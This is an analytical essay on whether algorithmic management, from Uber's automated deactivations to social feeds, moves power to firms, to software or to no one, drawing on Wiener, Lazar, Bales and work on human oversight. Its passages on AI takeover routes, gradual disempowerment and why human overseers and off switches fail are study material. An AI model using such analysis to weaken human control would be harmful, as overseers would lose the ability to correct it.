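# Whether present algorithmic control shifts power to AI or among humans

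## Two views of who gains when algorithms manage people

Algorithmic control is the use of automated systems to rank, price, assign, rate or exclude people at scale. Ride-hailing apps use these systems to match drivers with passengers and set fares, social networks to order the posts each person sees, and online marketplaces to decide which seller appears first. Some observers think this shifts power from workers, users and sellers to the firms that own the systems. Others think that in certain cases the firms have also lost control, so no human directs the result.

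The case of Abdifatah Abdalla, an Uber driver, shows why the question is hard to answer. In 2020 Uber closed his account after its app registered two login attempts from different devices far apart. Uber accused him of sharing the account, which he denies, as Hills reported in *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021). The Dutch court accepted a drivers' union's claim that Uber's algorithm had unlawfully fired the six drivers. But Uber had not contested the case, so the judgment came by default and is little evidence of what happened inside the company.

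People as well as software may have exercised power over Abdalla. A program compared two log-ins, but presumably an engineer had decided how far apart was too far, and a manager had wanted less fraud. In a related case, summarised by the Dutch law firm De Clercq, Uber said that its software only raises a signal, which a specialised team then investigates, and that two employees must agree before an account is closed. A district court believed this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found the human reviews not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023). The reviewers worked in Kraków, and the court could find no example of one of them talking to a blocked driver before making the final decision, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the facts.

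In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, gives the reason as the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed. It says that it never automated a permanent deactivation, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. If the authority is right, a computer made these decisions alone, but a firm may still have arranged for this and been able to change it. The authority held Uber responsible, and Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

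### How a ranking or dispatch system works

Systems of this kind follow much the same steps whether they handle posts or drivers. Suppose a passenger asks for a ride. The system first gathers candidates, in this case the free drivers within reach. It then predicts how likely each driver is to accept and how likely the passenger is to cancel during the wait. It weighs those predictions along with facts such as distance, and adds them into one score per driver. Finally, it sorts the drivers by score and offers the trip to the one with the highest. A driver six minutes away who nearly always accepts may rank above one who is three minutes away and often declines.

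A social feed follows the same steps in the same order, but its candidates are posts and it predicts likes, replies and shares. Exclusion adds only a cut-off. An account closes when its customer rating falls below some level or suspicion rises above one. Sterling reported that Uber's systems flagged drivers who seemed to take detours to inflate the fare, or to accept trips they did not mean to complete.

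The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the core of this design in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The game programs he discussed tried to win by putting numerical weights on things like pieces gained and freedom of movement, scoring each possible move, and playing the one with the highest total. A commercial system's weights instead serve its objective, the measurable quantity that the firm wants it to raise, such as completed trips or viewing time.

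Human influence can therefore be strong at one step and weak at the next. Executives may set the objective in a single meeting, while the predictions often come from a program fitted to millions of past records that no one at the firm has read. Asking whether "the company controls the algorithm" treats these steps as one.

The parties also differ in what they can do. The owner is the firm that deploys the system, including the executives and controlling shareholders who can change it or switch it off. Engineers build and tune it, and managers give them targets. Workers are the people the system sorts. Users receive the service and supply the system with data, sometimes with consequences they cannot see. A worker for the delivery platform Shipt told Human Rights Watch (2025) that her pay plummeted right after two customers gave her four stars, where she usually got five. Those customers affected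 her income, probably without knowing it, so it would be odd to say that they controlled it.

Workers often know very little about the algorithms' rules. Human Rights Watch examined seven large American platforms and found that six used algorithms with opaque rules to assign jobs and set pay. Drivers in the United Kingdom went to court in Amsterdam to get information about two of Uber's systems, which WageIndicator identifies as "batched matching" and "upfront pricing".

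### The owner-power view and the lost-control view

On the owner-power view, present cases of algorithmic control move power from workers, users and sellers to owners, who stay in charge. Software has extended management's reach, but management still serves the same people. The firm picks the objective, keeps the proceeds, and can rewrite the system whenever that is profitable. No foreman could watch 70,000 drivers, the number Hills gave for Uber in the United Kingdom, but an app can at very little cost per driver. The firm can also see rules that are hidden from the worker. A driver in Houston told Human Rights Watch, "They are like puppet masters," referring to the people who control drivers through the app.

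The best evidence for this view would be a record of an owner knowingly choosing a harmful setting, or rejecting a fix because it would reduce revenue. Quick changes after a fine or a scandal would also support it, since they show that the owner could have acted earlier. A case where an owner tried hard to stop some effect and failed would count against it.

The lost-control view holds that in some present cases no human steers the outcome, not even the owner, who still has the title and the income. This can be true even if the software wants nothing. An owner who can switch a system off still has little control if they do not know that something is going wrong, cannot tell which part to change, or would lose the business by switching it off. Software needs a measurable objective, so the owner gives it a proxy for the firm's real goal. The system raises the proxy in ways nobody planned, and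 executives learn of the side effects late or not at all. The best evidence for this view would be effects that hurt the owner, engineers who cannot explain their own system's output, and repairs that fail. A memo that predicted the harm before launch would be evidence against it.

Much of the evidence people cite in this argument fits both views equally well. Injuries to workers, for example, don't settle it, because workers lose out either way. Profit is weaker evidence than it seems, since a firm can earn money from an effect it never chose. But if the firm finds out and leaves the effect in place, that is a choice, and the case starts to look like power held by the owner. Useful evidence would therefore show what the owner knew, when it knew, and what a change would have cost.

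The two claims also differ in scope. The lost-control view is about some cases, so one well-documented example would establish it. A few examples would not show that lost control is usual, and the owner-power view could still describe an ordinary dispatch app better.

There is a similar disagreement about future AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans in general could gradually lose influence as AI takes over their work and decisions. A reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that if AI does what its makers want, power is far more likely to concentrate among a few humans.

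### Wiener, Samuel and an argument from 1960

Both views predate the smartphone. In December 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed Wiener's book *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. It would collect data on production, markets and opinion, predict how people would behave, and make the state the best-informed player in every game. Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, replied that such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He feared that one person, or "a block of human beings", would use it to increase their control over everyone else. That wording comes from the revised edition of 1954, but the first edition already warned against "purely selfish exploitation" of the new machines. The owner-power view applies Wiener's concern to firms instead of the state.

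Wiener also raises the other worry in the same book. A machine that learns, he wrote, is in no way obliged to decide as its users would have decided, or in ways they would find acceptable. He also counted corporations, armies and government bureaus as machines, with people as their parts. This makes it harder to treat "the owner" as a single mind. A firm can pursue a target that none of its executives would defend in private, and it is not obvious whether that counts as human control.

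By 1960 the second worry had become the main one. Wiener used the example of checkers programs that learned. Such a program stopped playing from time to time and went through the record of past games to calculate which weighting of the factors best matched the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that it had escaped its maker's fully effective control, even though the list of factors it could consider was fixed.

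Wiener argued that machines act so fast that people may understand what a machine did only long after it has finished, a problem that does not depend on the machine rebelling. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. An off switch does not help a person who lacks the information to use it. Wiener also described a factory owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity and is bankrupted by unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He therefore advised people to check, before starting a machine that nobody can stop in time, that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want.

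The factory is a very clear example because the loss falls on the owner, so nobody can say he secretly wanted it. But in Abdalla's case, the driver lost his income at once, while the large fine for Uber's deactivations came years later. The factory is also invented, and a real owner would surely notice the bottles piling up in the yard. The example is more convincing for effects that don't build up visibly, such as a slow change in what a platform's users read or how its drivers behave.

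Arthur Samuel, who had written a learning checkers program at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, barring malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or lesser ones that follow from them under the programmer's rules.

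This is a good reply to a claim that Wiener's argument did not need. Samuel was asking where a machine's purposes come from, while Wiener was asking whether anyone can foresee their consequences and step in soon enough. The bottle factory's purpose comes from a person, as Samuel's rule requires, and its owner still goes broke. Samuel's point therefore counts against the idea that software has seized power for itself, but leaves the lost-control view largely unaffected. It gives the owner-power side more support on responsibility, because if every purpose traces back to a person, "the computer did it" excuses no one. Wiener would have agreed, since in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness", a human failing.

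Two decades later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, judged that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified". He also thought Wiener had been too complacent in 1952 in expecting computers to stay far simpler than they became. Samuel's judgment settles little about algorithmic control today, since it came decades before ride-hailing apps and social feeds.

### Why the remedies differ

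If owners are in charge, the remedy is to curb owners. Human Rights Watch took this line in a study of nine countries. As *Human Rights Watch Report Pushes ILO Treaty For Gig Workers* recounts, it wants platforms to disclose how they set pay and assign tasks, and governments to require accessible appeals against automated decisions. It also asks for safety law that covers all platform workers and for the right to bargain collectively. Courts can enforce such demands. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the Amsterdam ruling, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The appeal court had also refused to accept trade secrets as a reason for withholding relevant information from the drivers.

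A duty to disclose achieves much less if the firm cannot explain why its system treats one driver worse than another. The firm then needs better ways to control the system: tests before launch, measurements of side effects, objectives closer to what people want, and models that engineers can inspect. A fine may push a firm to pay for these things, but it cannot produce knowledge that nobody has.

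If an owner is content with what its system does to drivers, better tools for steering the system will help the owner do the same thing more precisely.

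## What it means for power to pass to a person, to a machine or to no one

When a ride-hailing app closes a driver's account, the driver clearly loses something, but whether anyone else gains it is less clear and depends on what "power" means. Bales (2024) distinguished several meanings of the word in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* to work out what would follow if future AI systems seized power. The same distinctions are useful for analysing present software, even though it does not seize power.

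One meaning of power is power over someone, which is roughly the ability to get a person to do things they would not otherwise do. This isn't always bad. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players consent and benefit, so the coach doesn't seem to disempower them. Bales calls such power domination when it is illegitimate. Bales doesn't settle what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against the other person's interests or ignore those interests. Some philosophers think the mere ability to do so is enough for domination, so a boss who could fire people on a whim dominates them even if he never does.

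Power can also mean the capacity to do a wide range of things. Bales focuses mostly on people's ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming social ties, and calls the loss of this ability incapacitation. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation. A world under one human dictator would not count, because a human would still be deciding. The word therefore doesn't fit the owner-power view very well, because if a few executives shape society, humans are still making the decisions even though most people have lost their say.

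### A dispatch system, a feed and a pricing tool

A dispatch system is the easiest example of power over people. Drivers go where the app sends them, and they may take trips they dislike because refusing could count against them. They accepted the terms, much as the basketball players accept the coach. But a driver who can't see the rules, or reach a person who will listen, has little means of making the system respond to his interests, so this looks like domination by Bales's standard. The effect on what drivers can do is mixed, because the app lets someone with a car earn money without finding an employer, but closing a driver's account takes away that living. The app has little influence on the shape of society unless a large share of workers comes to depend on such apps.

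A social feed contains almost no orders, and any one post changes a reader very little. Its power comes from the number of readers. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) imagines an evenly divided electorate in which someone can shift every voter by a fraction of a per cent. With 10 million voters, making each one 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose a given party would move about 20,000 votes and create a lead of about 40,000. This would decide the election without anyone dominating a single voter in any serious sense. The feed is therefore the strongest candidate of the three for influence over society as a whole. Bales notes that an AI that steered civilisation by shaping people's beliefs and preferences would fall outside the definition of disenfranchisement, though it would raise similar issues.

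A pricing tool changes people's options. A passenger quoted $40 instead of $25 can refuse, and a rival may charge less, so the tool has little power over anyone with an alternative. If the passenger has no other way home, or if every rival uses the same tool, the passenger is closer to being forced to accept the fare. Higher prices also reduce what people can do with their money. The nearest of Bales's terms is incapacitation, although that is a strong word for the effect of a higher fare.

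### Whether software without aims can hold power

Lazar thinks a dispatch system could hold power over drivers even though it wants nothing from them. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) is about algorithmic intermediaries, the computer systems through which people now deal with one another, such as feeds, online marketplaces, Uber and the software that monitors Amazon's warehouse workers. These systems give the people who design or deploy them power over the people they connect. They also change the balance of power between users, for instance when a platform's incentives encourage some to harass others. Over time they reshape institutions and habits across society, often in ways their designers did not intend.

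When Lazar writes that an intermediary exercises power, he usually means that its designers or deployers do. One person can sometimes change such a system for billions of others, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he decided to alter Facebook's feed to reduce the spread of politically polarising posts. But Lazar allows that a system itself exercises power when its decisions materially affect people's prospects, options or attitudes in ways that its designers and deployers could not foresee and control beforehand. *Automatic Authorities* gives a rougher test, under which a system exercises power if it can substantially affect someone, it could have done otherwise, and no other agent effectively controls it. Neither test requires the system to be conscious or morally responsible.

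Lazar's main example is a chatbot whose developer trains it on a list of written principles. One copy of the model writes pairs of answers, another copy ranks them against the principles, and further training pushes the model towards the higher-ranked answers. The principles overlap and conflict. Anthropic's first list for its Claude models drew on both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The model therefore does most of the interpreting, and Lazar concludes that when it refuses a user's request, the company and the model both exercise power. But Lazar adds in a footnote to the same lecture that people's relations with bots still reduce to relations with the people behind them, though generative AI may change this.

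A system could pass this test merely by being unpredictable. Suppose Uber closed 100 accounts a week by lottery. Nobody could foresee or control which drivers would lose their accounts, and each draw could have come out differently. But it would be absurd to say that the lottery had power over the drivers, since Uber chose to hold the lottery, knows how many drivers it will remove, and can stop it. Lazar's condition makes more sense if it applies to the general pattern of a system's decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Likewise, the owner of a dispatch system doesn't need to know why one driver got a particular trip if waiting times and complaints stay where the owner wants them.

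Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further than Lazar by counting some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. In their view, something is an actor if others must arrange their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and can't easily bypass or override it. They point out that the law already treats corporations as actors without supposing they have minds.

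A dispatch app easily meets this standard for the driver, but the standard doesn't specify who must be unable to override the system. Drivers can't override the app but Uber can, which is the situation the owner-power view describes. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also say that such systems are partly opaque even to their designers, and hard to remove once an organisation has built its procedures around them. Those two claims matter much more for whether owners have lost control, and they need evidence from particular systems.

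On the opposing view, only people and organisations hold power, however complex their tools. Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that an agent needs its own intentions, an internal representation of its situation, alternatives to choose between, a moment of conscious decision, and responsibility for the result. On this account, AI systems get their purposes from outside, and any variation in their answers comes from randomness that developers deliberately built in. When a system doesn't do its job, manufacturers and operators adjust it as they would any other tool. Calling it an agent distracts from the companies and authorities that deploy it for their own purposes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent".

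This argument, like Samuel's reply to Wiener, is stronger on responsibility than on control. Rehak attributes crashes in high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, to complex randomness or error. If that is right, the machines didn't intend the crashes, but presumably their owners didn't either.

### The owner, the AI or no one

When people lose power to an automated system, that power may pass to the system's owner, to the AI or to no one. Bales lists three similar routes to human disempowerment. A group of humans might use AI to seize power from everyone else, AI systems might seize it themselves, or AI might make the world so complex that humans struggle to understand it and shape what happens.

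The idea that the AI gains power is the least convincing one for present feeds and dispatch systems. Bales's argument about takeover is strongest for systems with long-term goals that have no natural limit, such as making as much money as possible by any means. Choosing a driver for the next trip is a short-term, limited goal. A dispatch system might exercise power in Lazar's thin sense, but it would not use that power to get more.

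In a market panic, everyone can lose control at once. Suppose that thirty funds own the same share, which trades at $100, and that each fund's sale lowers the price by 50 cents. Ten funds have set their software to sell if the price falls below $95, another ten if it falls below $90 and the last ten if it falls below $85. Bad news takes the price to $94, so the first ten sell. Their sales push the price to $89, which triggers the next ten, and those push it to $84, which triggers the rest. Every program has done what its owner asked. Any owner could have switched off their own program, but that would have kept the price only 50 cents higher, too little to stop the other funds from selling, and that owner would have been left holding the shares as they fell.

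The owners lost their influence over the price, but the market did not gain it, because a market doesn't decide anything. Even Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, who are willing to treat software as an actor, say markets do not "act". Lazar also reserves the word "power" for agents and prefers other terms for the effects of social structures.

A trader who has bet on a fall in prices can profit from a panic without having caused it or been able to prevent it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper about people who take advice from an AI, requires any measure of power to track "steering, not luck". Power in this sense is the ability to change outcomes, however good or bad the available outcomes already are. By that standard, the trader gains money, which is useful for other things, but has no power over the price.

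Bales's distinctions explain how power can disappear in this way. Domination requires someone who dominates and someone who is dominated, but the power to do things can grow or shrink without passing from one party to another. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients who recover can also do more than before. A flood can destroy a village's ability to grow food without giving that ability to anyone.

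Bales also avoids calling power "zero-sum", because that would require a common unit in which gains and losses could cancel out. Such a unit is hard to identify in the case of Abdifatah Abdalla, the driver whom Uber accused of sharing his account. If his denial was true, he lost his income and Uber lost an honest driver without stopping any fraud, though it kept its power over the remaining drivers. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* avoids the problem by measuring a person's loss against what they could originally have attained, so the adviser need not have gained the same amount.

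### Systems that fail their owners and systems that serve them

Another way to divide the cases is by whose goals a system serves. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to other people. They call it socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. A system that serves its operator well but harms others is therefore directly aligned but socially misaligned.

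In two of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Mark develops a recommendation model to maximise engagement, meaning users' measured activity, on a social network. The software could be identical in both, but Mark reacts differently to its effects. In one, he finds out that the model has greatly increased political polarisation and does not change course. Korinek and Balwit class this as a failure of social alignment. In the other, he is dismayed to find that it increases polarisation. They class this as a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the model too narrow a goal.

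Mark's dismay is weak evidence about how much control he has, though. What he does after he learns of the effect is better evidence.

Mark picked the wrong goal, but direct alignment can also fail at other points. At 11 p.m., a man tells his phone to "call Jon", meaning his brother Jonathan, and the call wakes his boss instead. A developer who wants unbiased hiring removes race from the training data, but the model infers it from names, addresses and schools. This both fails the developer and harms applicants.

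Calling a system socially misaligned requires knowing what society wants, and people often disagree about that. Even majority votes may not settle the question, since majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Korinek and Balwit therefore apply the term only where a system goes against something that people generally agree on, such as not actively discriminating against minorities. Higher taxi fares on a rainy night probably don't qualify, since some people think they are fair. Harm to competitors may not qualify either, because a taxi company could lose most of its business to a better dispatch system that is aligned with both its owner and society.

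If the owner-power view is right, most harmful systems will turn out to be serving their owners. Evidence for the lost-control view should be sought first in systems that fail their owners, but failure alone isn't enough. The man who woke his boss can hang up, so he has hardly lost control of his phone. A failure of direct alignment supports the lost-control view only if it continues because the owner can't see it or can't fix it without giving up too much.

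The market panic complicates this mapping. Each fund's program was directly aligned with its owner, and the harm came from the programs acting together. Korinek and Balwit would call this an externality, a harm that falls on others without their agreement or compensation, which makes it a social problem. But none of the thirty owners chose the crash or could have stopped it alone.

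## What counts as human control over an automated decision system

The thirty owners in the market panic controlled their own programs but not the fall in price. Most work on defining control more precisely comes from people worried about weapons and other high-risk systems, but much of it also applies to taxi apps and feeds.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Many governments liked the phrase, though nobody had explained in detail what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions for it.

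They call one condition tracking, which requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. Its trainers wanted it to respond to the animal, but it labelled new photos correctly only because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

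The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Nobody meets the condition if a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that moral decisions are the commanders' job, while the commanders accept that job but overestimate the weapon, even if they all mean well. A firm could easily end up in the same position if its engineers know a ranking system's weaknesses but the executives who answer for the system don't.

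Having a person present is not enough for human control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but controls very little. People can also control a system without operating it. For example, if driverless cars handle cyclists badly, a city could keep the cars under control by separating them from cyclists with different lanes.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons, but they don't specify whose. They count a weapon as under control even when a commander uses it knowing that it can't comply with the laws of war, because it is doing what the commander wants. By the same reasoning, a dispatch app that ignores its drivers' interests can still be under human control if it closely follows the owner's. They accept, though, that people will disagree about which reasons are relevant in a given case.

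### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person who supervises a system and ask when that person actually reduces its risks. They give four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it.
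- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone whose job is so dull that their mind inevitably wanders lacks this.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

All four are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the job. People working with a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions committee may only need to be able to disregard the software's advice.

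The commander who knowingly breaks the laws of war has control according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, but is not an effective overseer according to Sterz and colleagues, because his intentions are wrong. Each definition suits its own purpose, but a test of who holds power cannot require good intentions. If it did, an executive who knowingly left a harmful setting in place would count as having lost control.

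### Evidence on the human in the loop

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and related documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that the great majority of research gives little reason to expect any of these approaches to work.

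People often defer to software even when other evidence contradicts it. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. People also override good advice. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently detained defendants whom a program had recommended releasing. Explaining the software's advice doesn't reliably help, and in some studies it made people trust wrong advice more. Training reduces the tendency to defer but doesn't remove it. Green thinks part of the problem is built into the job, because an agency usually buys software that predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to catch the software's mistakes.

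Staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were an exception, overriding many of their program's errors. Sterz and colleagues call the overall record mixed, and describe software that offers a short list of likely answers instead of one. People who had to choose from that list did better on certain tasks. Results seem to depend a lot on how the job is designed.

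More recent work looks at the overseers' experience. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. This is evidence about how overseers feel, which may not match how many errors they catch. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops to recommend stimulating tasks and more autonomy for overseers, but acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly.

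None of this shows that owners have lost control. The reviewers in Kraków whose work the Amsterdam court found largely symbolic had little power over Uber's system, but Uber had given them that role. Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors bore more of the responsibility because they had chosen to use the system.

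A weak reviewer is evidence for the lost-control view only where the owner relied on that reviewer to learn what was going wrong, because the owner then loses information too.

### How many responses a controller needs

Overseeing a system is difficult partly because an overseer has a limited number of possible responses. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety, which describes how that number limits what any controller can achieve. Ashby treated control as a game. *Ashby Ch 11*, a later rewrite of his chapter, gives an example in which a disturbance determines the row of a table, the controller sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where they meet is the outcome.

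| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

A controller that wants outcome a can always get it by answering disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If it loses response γ, it can still handle the first two disturbances, but the third will produce b or c whichever response the controller chooses. More skill would not help, because each of the three disturbances needs a different response.

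Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law's general form as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K. V(D) is the variety of disturbances, V(R) of responses and V(E) of outcomes, all measured here as logarithms. K stands for buffering, anything that absorbs disturbances without a response, such as thick walls that keep a house warm. With three disturbances, two responses and no buffering, the variety of outcomes is at least log₂3 − log₂2, or about 0.58 bits. This corresponds to 1.5 outcomes, so there will be at least two.

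The example works because no letter appears twice in a column. If one did, a single response would handle two disturbances, as often happens in real situations. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet this is enough for it to find food and avoid poison in a complicated environment. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, goes further and calls Ashby's principle a "limited tautology" rather than a general law.

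Even so, it helps explain how a handful of executives can run a system that makes millions of decisions. The software responds to each passenger and traffic jam, so the executives need enough responses only for the ways the software itself can go wrong. They also need to know which failure has occurred. Conant and Ashby added in 1970 that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates, so a firm with a poor model of its own system may choose the wrong response even when it has plenty available.

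### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for some machines nobody has enough control to be responsible. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it.
2. A person controls a machine only if they can predict what it will do.
3. Nobody can predict what a machine will do if it keeps learning while in use.
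4. Therefore nobody is responsible for what such a machine does.

One of his examples is an elevator system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so nobody there could have predicted or prevented the delay.

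The first premise is reasonable for moral blame. Legal liability sometimes requires less, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention strict liability, which requires only a fairly simple causal connection. But the premise matters less for power, because if premises 2 and 3 are true, nobody controls the machine, regardless of who is held liable.

Premise 2 is the weakest. Matthias supports it by pointing to operating manuals, which tell operators what a machine will do so they can decide how to use it. But an owner can control a pattern without predicting single cases, as in the example of closing Uber accounts by lottery. Feedback can also replace prediction. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C without a weather forecast because it measures the temperature and corrects it. In a footnote, Matthias rejects the statistical point about patterns because knowing that 97% of elevators run close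 to their best performance guarantees nothing about the other 3%. That objection holds for the stranded executive, but the building's owner may only need good service on most days.

Premise 3 is partly true. Matthias explains that a neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly, so people have to infer its behaviour from tests. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make errors. But engineers can limit what such a system does, for instance with a rule that any elevator call older than five minutes takes priority. They can also stop the learning before release and test the finished version, although tests only catch the problems that somebody thought to test for. Like Wiener, Matthias worries about machines that are too fast for people to supervise, such as the controller of 16 elevators in a 90-floor building. People can still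 read its records the next morning, but that is soon enough for only some harms.

Another reply, to the argument as a whole, is that somebody chose to install the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they knew it was random. Matthias partly concedes this, since he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. But he answers that there may be no safer alternative, and that society can't do without learning machines for jobs like planetary exploration and medical diagnosis. This is convincing for a Mars rover, since a radio signal can take 20 minutes to arrive, but less convincing for a news feed, which could show posts in order of date.

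The reply is a good argument about responsibility, but it doesn't establish control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss a driver who gets drunk, knowing that he will drive home, and causes a serious accident. He is responsible because he chose to drink, but nobody would say that he was in control of the car. An owner who releases an unpredictable system may likewise be fully to blame for its effects but unable to control them.

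### Controlling the objective and controlling the effects

Matthias's elevator also shows how an owner can choose a system's goal and still be surprised by the result. The system is set to minimise average waiting time across all its users. If 100 people use it in an hour and each waits 40 seconds, the average is 40 seconds. If 99 of them wait 20 seconds and the executive waits half an hour, the average is 37.8 seconds. The second average is lower, so a system following the owner's goal will strand the executive.

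The owner in this example has complete control of the objective but may not control its effect. If the building manager hears about the executive and changes the objective so that one very long wait counts for more than many short ones, the owner has steered the effect. If nobody records individual waits, the problem continues while the average looks better than ever.

Evidence that a firm chose to maximise clicks therefore does little to show whether the firm controls the effects on readers, unless the evidence also shows that the firm expected those effects or found out about them.

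### The off switch

An owner can nearly always turn a system off, but this may not guarantee control. Sterz and colleagues call a stop button a pseudo-option if it is broken and pressing it changes nothing. They count a working button as a real option even when using it is unattractive, such as when it would halt an entire production line for no reason.

An owner who could stop a harmful system only by bankrupting the firm has that option mostly in name, even though the system would stop. Similarly, a person with a gun to their head can refuse to hand over their wallet, but few people would say that someone who handed it over did so freely. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose theory Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on, list coercive threats among the things that excuse people. The owner will also almost never shut the system down, so anyone it harms can expect it to keep running.

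A cost is bearable if the firm could pay it and stay in business, even if shareholders would not consider it worth paying. This needs defining because every owner will claim that a remedy would ruin the firm. Suppose a platform makes $100 million a year in profit and could remove a harmful effect for $3 million. An owner who refuses is making a choice, even if the harm costs the firm nothing. If the only remedy would close the business, the owner is unable to fix the problem rather than unwilling. A remedy costing $60 million is harder to judge, but the firm would survive it, so refusing it also looks more like unwillingness than inability.

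The relevant cost is also the cost of the cheapest change that would work. An off switch has only two positions, so Ashby's argument suggests it is a poor match for a system that can go wrong in many ways. Most owners have finer controls, such as changing one weight in a score or withdrawing a feature in one city.

Sometimes owners can't change a system because of something they did earlier. Van den Hoven argues that if a pilot fails to check an aircraft's systems before take-off and they later prevent him from avoiding a collision, he can be responsible because of that earlier failure. A firm that lets its whole business depend on software it can't adjust is in a similar position. Rivals can also make a change unaffordable, but competition is a separate matter.

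### Four control questions

These arguments reduce to four questions about an owner and a particular effect of its system:

1. Did the owner choose the system's objective?
2. Could the owner foresee the effect?
3. Did the owner learn of the effect?
4. Could the owner change the effect at a bearable cost?

The question about the objective comes from tracking, since a system can hardly follow the owner's reasons if someone else set its goal. The question about foresight comes from tracing and from Matthias's concern with prediction. Learning of the effect is a form of epistemic access, and it allows control by feedback where foresight fails. The last question combines causal power with requisite variety and the off-switch problem. None of the questions is about intentions, because a person with bad intentions can still have control.

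The third and fourth questions matter most, since an owner who learns of an unforeseen effect and can afford to change it controls it from then on. But a firm that suspects a problem and decides not to measure it has also made a choice, so ignorance counts as lost control only if the firm could not easily have found out.

A household thermostat is clearly under human control. The owner sets it to 20 °C and knows roughly what will happen. If the bedroom gets too hot because the thermostat measures only the hall's temperature, the owner notices on the first night and turns down the bedroom radiator.

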